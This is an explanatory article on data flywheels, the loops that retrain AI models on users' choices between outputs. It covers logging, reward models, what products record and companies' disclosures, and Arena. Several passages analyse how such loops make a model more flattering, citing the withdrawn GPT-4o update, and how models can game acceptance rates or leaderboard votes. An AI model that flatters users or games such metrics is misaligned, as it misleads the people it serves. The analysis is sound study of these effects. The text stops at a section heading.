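# Data flywheels that retrain models on users' choices between outputs

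## How a user's choice can end up changing a model

A data flywheel is a loop in which a company trains the next version of an AI model on data from people's use of the current one, then deploys the new version. In some flywheels, this data consists of users' choices between outputs, such as accepting one suggestion and rejecting another, asking for a new attempt, pressing a thumbs-up or picking the better of two answers.

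OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes answers a question twice and shows the two answers side by side. A user who disliked this quoted the on-screen text in a forum post, *Stupid Feature*: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations, unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out gives feedback, the whole conversation around that feedback may still be used for training.

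Suppose a user asks a model for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler and gets two answers. Answer A is four curt sentences, while answer B is longer and opens by telling the user how patient they have been. The user clicks B. It takes six steps to get from that click to a changed model: logging, filtering, scoring, weight update, testing and release.

### What there is to change

A language model can be described as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given context. If x is the context (the request and the conversation so far) and y is an answer, then π(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when it gets x. The same weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine all of these probabilities. Training changes the weights so that some answers become more likely and others less likely.

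Companies train a usable policy in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a model that predicts the next word. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, which experts write or review, according to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*. This stage requires someone to provide a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only requires people to say which of two answers is better. Each choice makes a preference pair. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

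OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way, using the choices of people it had hired for the job. At launch, OpenAI said it took conversations between these trainers and the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, sampled several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings to train reward models, used those models to fine-tune the chatbot, and repeated the process several times.

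### From the click to the next version

The boiler letter example below combines steps from several companies' published accounts, and a given company may skip or reorder some of them.

The process starts when a user's choice is logged. Google's *Feedback* policy for Google AI Studio, where people try out the company's models, lists the data recorded with a vote: the prompt, the response options shown, the preferred one, the model's settings and which model wrote the response. Keeping the rejected answer is useful because the two answers form a preference pair, showing that the user chose answer B over answer A. Without A, the log would show only that the user received B and did not complain.

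Filtering then removes much of the data. OpenAI excludes new conversations from people who have opted out and takes steps to reduce personal information in the rest. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's social chatbots. They get too much daily traffic for Meta to train on all of it, so it keeps a sample. The boiler letter might drop out because it contains a street address, or because the sample already has plenty of complaints to landlords.

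So far the click concerns one letter. To bear on anything else it has to become a score that also applies to answers nobody has compared, and this is the reward model's job. Call the score r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the chance of a person preferring B to A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

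When two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts r until the predicted chances fit the logged choices as closely as possible. The formula doesn't include the user's reason for choosing, so after enough pairs like the boiler letter, the reward model may learn to give high scores to clear writing, length or compliments, any of which would fit the log.

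The weight update changes the policy itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them using a weighted set of reward signals (are they correct, are they safe, do users like them), and the update makes highly rated responses more likely. The boiler letter need not appear at this stage, because the reward model is scoring new letters, recipes and bug fixes written by the model. This is how a choice in one conversation affects conversations that have nothing to do with boilers. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model.

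Before release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety checks on the candidate and has experienced staff talk with it. It then runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. Users' choices thus enter the loop a second time, now to evaluate the model. Another forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes a prompt that reads "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." A click under that line may only help decide whether the version ships, or it may also end up in a training set, and the user sees the same two boxes in both cases.

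After the new version is released, people choose between answers that it writes, and the cycle repeats. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes one such round. Round t begins with two policies fitted to all the data collected so far. The procedure draws a prompt, draws one answer from each policy, and records which answer wins. It does this m times before the next update, and m is large because updating a large model takes a lot of compute. Each round's data therefore depend on what the policies learned in earlier rounds, unlike a fixed set of examples.

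### Annotators and users

Human feedback has usually come from people paid to give it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish human feedback, which comes from expert annotators with predefined guidelines, from user feedback, which is sparse, often a yes or a no, and occasionally adversarial.

The meaning of a choice between two responses can depend on the instructions given to the person choosing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers on one task had to choose the more helpful and honest response, while workers on the other tried to provoke bad behaviour and had to choose the more harmful one. The two groups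 used nearly the same screen, but Anthropic knew whether a click marked the more helpful response or the more harmful one because it had set the task.

ChatGPT users aren't given a task when they are shown two answers, so a click on B may mean that its letter was better, that the user liked its compliment, or that the user wanted to dismiss the comparison. *Stupid Feature* complains of having to choose between two answers that were practically the same, and at other times between two that were wrong.

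Guidelines only partly determine what annotators choose, though. Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (June 2023), written for people rating pairs of chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 8, defines "helpful" as whatever the rater personally finds more useful. Bai and colleagues also mostly left their crowdworkers to their own intuitions, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The workers often preferred answers with dead links, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Using annotators mainly gives a company control, because it can instruct them, check their work and stop hiring the careless ones.

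### A short history, to 2023

Training on users' behaviour is older than chatbots. Search engines were learning from it in the early 2000s, and recommender systems have long trained on clicks. Training a recommender on clicks changes how it ranks films or articles that other people made, but training a language model on clicks also changes what it writes.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to apply the idea to conversation. Its "self-feeding chatbot" estimated from each reply how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was high, the partner's reply became a new example to imitate. If it was low, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and kept the answer as training data. The researchers retrained it periodically. On a test of picking the right reply out of 20, a bot that began with 20,000 human conversation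 examples improved from 30.3% to 39.7% after 120,000 examples from deployment were added, while one that began with 131,000 improved from 44.7% to 46.3%. The users were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, so this was not deployment in the usual sense.

In 2019, Hancock and colleagues also tried training the bot on its own replies, keeping those that seemed to have satisfied the partner. With the larger starting set, this lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.4%. This variant is the closest to a present-day flywheel, in which the approved outputs are the model's own.

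In its 2022 work, Anthropic repeated this loop roughly every week for about five weeks. It updated the preference model (its name for the reward model) and the policy, then sent the new models back to the crowdworkers, who made 22,000 new comparisons. The crowdworkers preferred the resulting models. Bai and colleagues caution that the pool of workers changed along the way and probably got better, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, though they also ran a controlled experiment with the amount of data held fixed. Meta followed a similar weekly schedule with its Llama 2 models, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

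In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called their training plan continual learning, with a footnote explaining that training would run in successive large batches and the model would not change while people talked to it. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported on the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Evaluators judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

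In the smaller trials behind that figure, Xu and colleagues tested several ways of using the data on a model with three billion parameters. They measured, among other things, how far its replies overlapped with experts' replies. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings lowered the overlap score from 16.5 to 15.2. Training a reward model on the ratings first, and using it to label all of the bot's turns, raised the score to 16.8. Adding crowdworkers' labels and safety data to the reward model raised it to 17.5. So the bot's own approved outputs could help after all, if a reward model was used instead of training directly on the ratings. The model, the method and the data all differed from those of 2019, and it is hard to say which made the difference.

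In the same work, a reward model trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users distinguished good turns from bad with 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test set, which favours the second model, but that model had only about a quarter as much training data.

By September 2023, Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, was also using the annotators' two-box screen. Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Bard With Side By Side Drafts* that Bard occasionally showed users two drafts and asked them to select one. Users could instead state no preference or opt out.

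### Why companies want the loop

The plainest reason to train on users' conversations is cost. Hancock and colleagues described conversations after deployment as usually abundant, specific to the task and cheap, since they happen anyway. Shuster and colleagues argued that paid data collection does not scale far enough, and that crowdworkers may not care about the same things as real users.

BlenderBot offers some evidence for the second point. The original bot's safety filter was trained on public datasets, most of them written by crowdworkers. On conversations from the public deployment, it scored 51 out of 100 at recognising unsafe messages. After retraining on data that included those conversations, it scored 98. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because the old filter was running during the deployment, so any unsafe message that got through was one it had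 missed. Still, the public was evidently saying things that the crowdworkers had not thought of.

A company can train on users' feedback without making it the main signal. Meta still relies mainly on trained annotators' preferences for its social chatbots and treats users' reactions as a noisy supplement. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days.

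The effect of a user's choice on a model depends on what the company does with it. Some ways of selecting between outputs leave the model unchanged. In Google's 2024 description of Gemini, the app drafts several responses, removes those that fail a safety check, ranks the rest and shows the best one. The ranking determines what the user reads but doesn't change π(y | x), the model's probability of producing response y to prompt x. Similarly, if a user compares two drafts of a letter to a landlord and clicks answer B, the model stays the same if the click only determines which letter is sent. Once the pair of answers goes through scoring and a weight update, the model becomes more likely to write responses that the reward model treats as similar to B, even for people who never compared answers.

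Users' choices can also change a model indirectly. A company might keep clicks out of training and use them only to decide which candidate version to release, so that no click directly changes the model's weights. But if users favour the version that pays compliments, and the company builds its next candidates from that version, the model's outputs will still become more flattering. This makes it harder to separate choices that only decide which outputs get used from choices that teach the model to produce what users choose.

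## What products record, and which companies say they train on it

For each product, there are three separate things to check: whether it records users' choices, whether the company's terms permit training on them, and whether the company has said it trained on them. A company may have no right to train on the choices it records, or may not use the right it has. Only a company's statement that it trained on users' choices shows that they reached a model's weights.

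Even then, the company may have used only the text of the conversation and not the user's choice between answers. With the boiler letter from the previous section, OpenAI could train on the conversation as an example of what people ask for and ignore the click on answer B.

### The signals, by type of product

| Product | What the user does | How a company can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A verdict on one answer |
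| | Picks one of two answers shown side by side | A preference pair |
| | Asks for the answer again | The first attempt fell short |
| Social chat, such as Meta's AI characters | Reacts with a heart or a thumb emoji | Approval or disapproval of the last message |
| | Writes again within 10 minutes | The message held the user's interest |
| | Writes a comment about the message | Something needs fixing |
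| Code completion, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor Tab | Accepts, modifies or rejects a suggestion | The suggestion was right, nearly right or wrong |
| Coding agents, such as Cursor's Composer | Keeps the agent's edit in the code, or removes it | The edit worked, or it did not |
| | Sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | The agent missed the point |
| Image generators, such as Midjourney | Enlarges one picture from a set, or ranks pictures | That picture was the best of those on offer |
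| Comparison sites, such as Arena | Votes between answers from two unnamed models | One model did better on this prompt |

The right-hand column gives the company's interpretation, which can be wrong. The social chat rows follow Nie and colleagues, who assume that users who keep talking found the last message engaging and satisfactory.

Some of these acts are deliberate feedback, such as clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which most people have no reason to do. Others are part of using the product, so the company gets them from everyone. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the developer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the prediction appears on screen and the developer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles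 over 400 million requests a day. Many of those requests produce no visible suggestion, but each time one does, Cursor learns whether the developer accepted it.

Feedback takes longer to arrive for coding agents, which carry out a whole task instead of completing a line. Most sessions with Cursor's agent, Composer, are still short, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work unattended for longer, with the user returning every few hours or less often. Cursor would then get feedback less often, but each response would be about a finished piece of work.

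Products that record a user's choice usually record much of its context too. For Copilot, its coding assistant, GitHub lists the outputs a developer accepted or modified, thumbs ratings, the prompt, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the repository's structure and how the developer navigates it. When a Claude user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and any custom style the user has set, but not raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. Training requires context because a rating is of little use without the question and answer, but this also means one click can give the company a long conversation.

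### Cursor and Meta describe the training itself

Cursor confirms the most about training on users' choices. Jain says the company trains Tab on the suggestions people accept and reject, and Jackson and colleagues describe extending the method to Composer, with users' responses as the reward. In both cases, Cursor uses the choices to update the model's weights within hours.

Jackson and colleagues are less specific about which responses count. They report two user measures from A/B tests of Composer: the share of the agent's edits that stay in the code and the share of users who send a dissatisfied follow-up. They also say that part of the reward comes from the agent's edits. The post presents edit survival as a way of comparing versions, though it would also be natural to reward it.

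Cursor said in 2025 that it does not train on the code of users who turn on Privacy Mode, which is on by default for team accounts. When the mode is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions and train on them.

Meta's confirmation comes from a research paper by Nie and colleagues, which covers chatbots that Meta released on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger from July 2024. They tested five signals: whether the user continued the conversation, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. For most signals, they trained a small model to predict whether a response would trigger that signal. They used only continuation and thumbs-up to help select the responses that the next version would learn to imitate, because those two performed most consistently.

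Meta collected thumbs-down reactions, had a use in mind for them and experimented with them, but still left them out of that selection. Three of the five signals on Meta's list of recorded signals were not training signals. When other companies publish only a list of what they record, readers can't assume that they train on everything on it.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on European adults' conversations with its Meta AI assistant and on their public posts, and it gave them a form to object. It excluded private messages between friends and family.

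### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a common template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must disclose whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with any of their products, including their AI models. The form requires a yes or no answer, so some companies that had said only that they may train on such data must state whether they did.

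The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin tracks how well companies comply. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The lab has found 80 summaries and identified 46 models that seemed to need one but had none, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and several versions of Gemini. It grades the summaries from A+ to F, and gave those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 a D+ for usefulness.

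The section on user data shows why the grades are low. It has two yes-or-no questions, one about interactions with the model and one about the provider's other services, and a space for describing those services. Neither question covers whether users' ratings or choices served as a training signal, so a company that trained on the text of conversations would give the same answer as one that rewarded its model for every thumbs-up.

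### OpenAI

OpenAI's opt-out default for training on ChatGPT conversations also covers tasks that individuals give to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says Temporary Chats are exempt for as long as they remain temporary. In March 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT, Sora and Operator as examples of its services for individuals. The version of its help page from around June gives ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI also says there that Codex has a separate control for training on a user's full working environment, and that the ChatGPT settings do not affect this control.

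The default is the opposite for business customers. OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API, which other companies use to build on its models, unless the customer opts in. API customers can choose to share feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, or their inputs and outputs. OpenAI gives no retention period on its help page about training, and warns there that legal developments may affect how long it keeps some data.

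OpenAI gives a firmer answer on whether it trained on user interactions in the European summary for its current flagship, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It answers "No" for interactions with Astra and "Yes" for interactions with its other services, which include people's conversations with earlier models in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI probably answered "No" for Astra because the public had not yet used it. The summary is dated 2 September, a day before the model's release.

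The summary doesn't mention ratings or side-by-side picks. The best evidence on those is still OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, in which the company confirms that it used thumbs ratings as a reward. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it mentions side-by-side picks only as a measure in A/B tests. OpenAI records those picks and its terms permit training on them, but this doesn't establish that it has used them as a reward.

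### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) introduced a setting that allows the company to train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. The setting applies only to new or resumed chats.

Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms, reported that Anthropic had previously trained on such data only if users turned the setting on, and could now do so unless they turned it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The two descriptions are compatible, since users do have a choice and someone who accepts the default has agreed to training.

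Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. A user who allows training can still keep a conversation out of future training by deleting it.

Anthropic has separate rules for feedback. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Anthropic does not train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training. It may use conversations it flags for a safety review to train the models its safeguards team relies on, whether or not the user has allowed training.

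Anthropic exempts Claude for Work, the API and other commercial services from training by default, but says it may train on a commercial user's chats or coding sessions if the user reports a bug or clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An employee who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer may therefore allow training on data that the employer assumed was exempt. OpenAI similarly treats feedback from individuals who have opted out as permission to train, as the previous section described.

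Anthropic revised its privacy policy twice more in 2026 without changing the default. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the January changes as minor. The July changes concern connected apps, age and identity checks, and research studies, and Anthropic repeats there that users can control whether it trains on their conversations.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers "Yes" to both questions about user data. Unlike OpenAI's summary, it names thumbs and feedback buttons as one way a chat can become available for training. It also mentions data from employees' use of internal versions, which may explain why the answer about the model itself was already "Yes" on the day of release. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic writes that the training mix may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

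Anthropic confirms that it trained on user interactions, which goes further than having permission to do so. But its statement about feedback is still qualified with "may", and the summary describes a thumbs rating as a way for a conversation to enter the training data. The summary doesn't establish that the model learned to produce answers that get a thumbs-up. Anthropic does list preference data from reinforcement learning among its training text, but those preferences could come from users, paid annotators or both.

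### GitHub, Google and Midjourney

GitHub made the largest change to a default in 2026. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, it announced that from 24 April it would train on interactions with Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opted out. Users who had already opted out of GitHub's earlier data collection remain opted out. Copilot Business and Enterprise are exempt, as are enterprise-owned repositories.

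GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is only stored there. But when a developer on one of the covered plans uses Copilot on that code, the parts Copilot processes become interaction data, which GitHub may train on. GitHub may also share this data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model providers. The announcement does not specify a retention period.

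GitHub also says it has already done this on a smaller scale, training on interactions by Microsoft employees over the previous year. It reports that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages but gives no figures. Acceptance rate is also a weak test of whether the model improved, because the training data includes accepted suggestions. A model trained on them might get more acceptances by writing better code or by learning what people tend to accept. In the announcement, GitHub confirms past training only on the employees' data and describes training on the public's data as a future step.

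OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all exclude business customers' data from training by default, but include individuals' data unless they opt out. The choices available for training therefore come mostly from people on personal plans, although businesses use the resulting models too. If the two groups prefer different answers, the individuals' preferences have more influence on the next version.

According to the Gemini app's privacy notice in 2025, Google saved adults' activity by default and used it to improve its AI. It kept this activity for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. If human reviewers had seen a conversation, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Turning off activity saving reduced retention to 72 hours. Google does not use Workspace customers' data to train models for others without permission.

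Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists users' interactions with the model among the training data, subject to Google's terms and users' settings. It is unclear from the card whether Google also used people's choices as a training signal, either the votes it records in AI Studio or the selections Gemini users make between drafts.

Midjourney, which generates pictures, comes close to confirming that it has trained on users' choices. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation of their training data. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* lists data that users provide through the service and, separately, human annotations, ratings and preferences that "help reinforce model learning". Midjourney's users supply preferences whenever they enlarge one picture out of a set of four or rank pictures. But the documentation doesn't state that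 the preferences used in training came from users, and Midjourney could have hired raters, as OpenAI did for the first ChatGPT.

Midjourney's European summary, the *Public Summary of Training Content*, adds little about training on user data. It refers readers to the company's privacy policy and terms of service, and the terms give Midjourney a perpetual licence to users' prompts and pictures. AIAL grades the summary D for transparency, among the lowest marks on its list.

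### Arena, a flywheel that rivals share

Unlike these companies, which each learn from their own users, Arena (formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena) collects choices that many competing developers can learn from. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names.

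Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn users' votes into a ranking of whole models rather than single answers. Developers advertise high rankings, so they have a reason to train for them.

Developers can get training data from Arena in several ways. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. Under a policy from March 2024, Arena periodically publishes about a fifth of its votes, with the prompts and both answers. It offers developers early access to the part of this data that involves their own models. A visitor who votes for one company's answer may therefore be supplying a preference pair to a competitor.

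In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them.

They then tested how much training on Arena data helps. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, and compared its answers with those of a Llama model of about the same size. Both models answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, and another AI model judged the answers. The fine-tuned model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% with the 30% mixture and 49.9% with the 70% mixture, a relative gain of 112% from the first to the last. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not improve, so the model had become better at answering the kind of prompt that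 Arena's visitors write without becoming more knowledgeable.

Arena objected that this experiment involved no human voters. ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an automated judge, so a gain there may not mean an equal gain on the live site. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure, but the experiment still shows that a modest amount of the site's data can greatly improve a model on similar prompts. A developer competing for rank would want that advantage whatever its exact size. Arena also disputed the paper's account of how it treats open models, and published figures showing that they had a larger share of the site's activity.

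Singh and colleagues' other main finding is that developers can benefit from selection alone, without training on votes. Arena let developers test unreleased models privately, and Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each receive a somewhat noisy score, the highest score will overstate that model's quality by luck alone, which benefits a developer that releases only the top scorer. Arena replied that it publishes scores only for models that developers release, and that the effect is small, around 11 points on its scale after 50 tests, because a lucky early score is corrected as new votes arrive.

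Variants can also differ by more than noise. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Arena in April 2025 ranked second, but the version it released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it. A gap that large is hard to explain by luck, and suggests that Meta had trained the entered version to write the kind of answer that wins votes. Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was a customised model, optimised for human preference.

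## When selection becomes something the model has learned

A company can use the click on answer B, the letter that opens with a compliment, in four ways. Only two of them change the weights of the model that writes the letters.

| Use of the click | What changes | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to show | The outputs that people see | Switch off the ranking or filter |
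| Choosing which version to release | The set of weights that people use | Bring back the earlier version |
| Training a reward model, which then trains the policy | The reward model's weights, then the policy's | Refit the reward model and retrain the policy from an earlier copy |
| Training the policy directly | The policy's weights | Go back to an earlier copy of the policy |

Switching off a ranking restores the old behaviour because the policy never changed. Restoring an earlier version of the model is nearly as simple, and OpenAI did it within days when it withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Once a policy has trained on a click, though, a company has no practical way to remove the effect of that click alone. Each update adjusts billions of weights, and those same weights hold everything else the policy learned in that run. Going back to an earlier copy therefore removes the useful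 learning too.

A separate reward model gives the company an extra chance to catch a problem. Before the policy trains on the reward model's scores, staff can use it to score a few hundred test letters. If adding only a compliment raises a letter's score, they can refit the reward model first. With direct training, the problem first shows up in the letters the policy writes.

### Copilot's filter and Tab's reward

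A tool that suggests code as people type often interrupts them with something they don't want, and GitHub and Cursor dealt with this problem in different ways. De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024), in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, cite a finding by Copilot's developers that users ignored about two thirds of the suggestions they saw.

Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, took apart GitHub's Copilot extension and found that it computed a "contextual filter score" to decide whether to ask the model for a suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the extension didn't send the request. The score came from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The 11 features included the programming language, whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the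 cursor. An opening parenthesis had a weight of 0.932 and a closing one −0.999, which makes sense because code that ends in a closing parenthesis is often complete.

The filter scored the place in the code before there was any suggestion, although Jain describes it as skipping suggestions with a low score. It is unclear what GitHub trained the filter to predict, but Jain guesses that it was the chance of acceptance. If so, users' choices trained the filter but not the model that wrote the code. Thakkar found no sign of the filter in the Copilot panel that developers could open to ask for a longer list of suggestions.

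Cursor considered a separate filter for Tab and decided to train Tab itself. Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the developer accepts, −0.25 for one that the developer rejects, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25

Showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only if p is above 25%. At p = 40% it earns 0.15 on average, and at p = 10% it loses 0.15. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the rewards. Rewards of 1 − c for an acceptance and −c for a rejection set the threshold at c, so 0.85 and −0.15 would match the 15% threshold of Copilot's filter. If rejections carried no penalty, Tab would do best by showing every suggestion with any chance of being accepted.

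Both the filter and the reward can hold back suggestions that developers are unlikely to accept, but the reward can also change what the model writes. Under the simplified reward, a closing bracket that 90% of developers accept gets an average reward of 0.65. A ten-line function that 40% accept gets 0.15, even though it may save far more work. Training on this reward would push Tab towards suggesting closing brackets. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. Jain doesn't explain why size matters, but avoiding this problem would be a good reason.

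A filter can cause a milder version of the problem. De Moor and colleagues discuss a filter that Mozannar and colleagues designed for Copilot, which could hide 53% of suggestions while guaranteeing that developers would have rejected 91% of those it hid. Mozannar and colleagues found that optimising for acceptance rate leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions. If a filter hides the long suggestions, the company can bring them back by switching it off, which it can't do if training has made the model stop writing them.

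### How a small preference compounds

Suppose a share x of a model's answers flatter the user. (In the previous sections, x stood for the context of an answer.) The model independently writes two answers to each request, and the user picks one. When only one answer flatters the user, the user picks it with probability q.

Both answers flatter in x² of the pairs, and then the winner is certain to flatter. Exactly one flatters in 2x(1 − x) of the pairs, and a fraction q of those produce a flattering winner. The share of flattering answers among the winners is therefore

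x' = x² + 2x(1 − x)q = x + x(1 − x)(2q − 1)

If 10% of answers are flattering and users pick the flattering one 60% of the time, then x' = 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.118, so 11.8% of the answers that users pick are flattering.

If the weights stay frozen, the model will keep writing flattering answers 10% of the time, and flattering answers will remain 11.8% of those users pick.

If the company trains the next version on the winners, that version gives flattering answers 11.8% of the time, and users' slight preference then raises the share again. The share reaches 22% after five rounds, about 43% after ten, and 85% after twenty. Throughout, users still pick the flattering answer only six times out of ten when they have the choice, so the model moves much further than their preference might suggest.

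Growth is slow at first because users can express the preference only when exactly one of the two answers flatters, and such pairs are rare when few answers flatter. If the model never flatters, x stays at zero, because in this calculation training on winners can only make existing behaviour more common.

The calculation assumes that if 11.8% of the training answers flatter, 11.8% of the next version's answers will too. Real models don't match their training data this exactly. The share might shift by less if the training run is short or mixes in other data, or by more if the model generalises from compliments about patience to other kinds of praise.

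A reward model can make the share of flattering answers grow much faster. Suppose it learns from these 60–40 choices to score flattering answers slightly higher, and the company then uses rejection sampling, generating two answers and keeping the one with the higher score. If the answers are otherwise equal, the flattering one is now kept from every mixed pair, although users chose it only 60% of the time. With q equal to 1, the share rises from 10% to 19%, 34% and 57% in three rounds.

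### Retraining on chosen outputs in general

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same thing happens with any trait that users prefer. One of its examples is Midjourney, where users choose one picture out of four to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, contains pictures that users enlarged, so a developer that trains on it is training on users' choices even if it has never collected any itself.

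In their model of the process, users choose among K outputs, and the chance of choosing an output is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next version then trains only on the winners. If it reproduces them exactly, the probability of an output y changes from one round to the next as follows:

p(y) in the next round = p(y) in this round × H(y)

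H(y) is K times the chance that y wins against K − 1 other outputs drawn from the current model. Outputs that win more often than average have an H above 1 and become more common. With K = 2, this reduces to the flattery formula, and if users pick flattery 60% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.41. H cannot exceed K, so one round can at most double an output's probability when users choose between two outputs, or quadruple it when they choose among four.

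Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1) / K) × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward among the original model's outputs. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance, so the process continues as long as some of the model's outputs have a higher reward than others. It ends when the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Outputs that users liked almost as much disappear along with the bad ones.

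This process is closely related to RLHF, which usually penalizes the model for moving away from the original model. If K is very large, t rounds of training on winners give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t. A company that keeps retraining on the outputs people liked is therefore doing something like RLHF with a steadily weaker penalty, although the model receives no scores and never trains on a rejected output.

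Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on a model that generates small pictures from ten classes, such as planes, cats and ships. They used a classifier in place of users. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and trained on the 2,500 that were selected. When the reward was the classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show a plane, the model was producing almost only planes within ten rounds.

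In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the mix of classes became increasingly uneven because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Flattery could spread in the same way even if users don't care for it. If clear letters happened to contain more compliments, users who chose letters for their clarity would also be selecting for compliments.

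### What mixing in real data does

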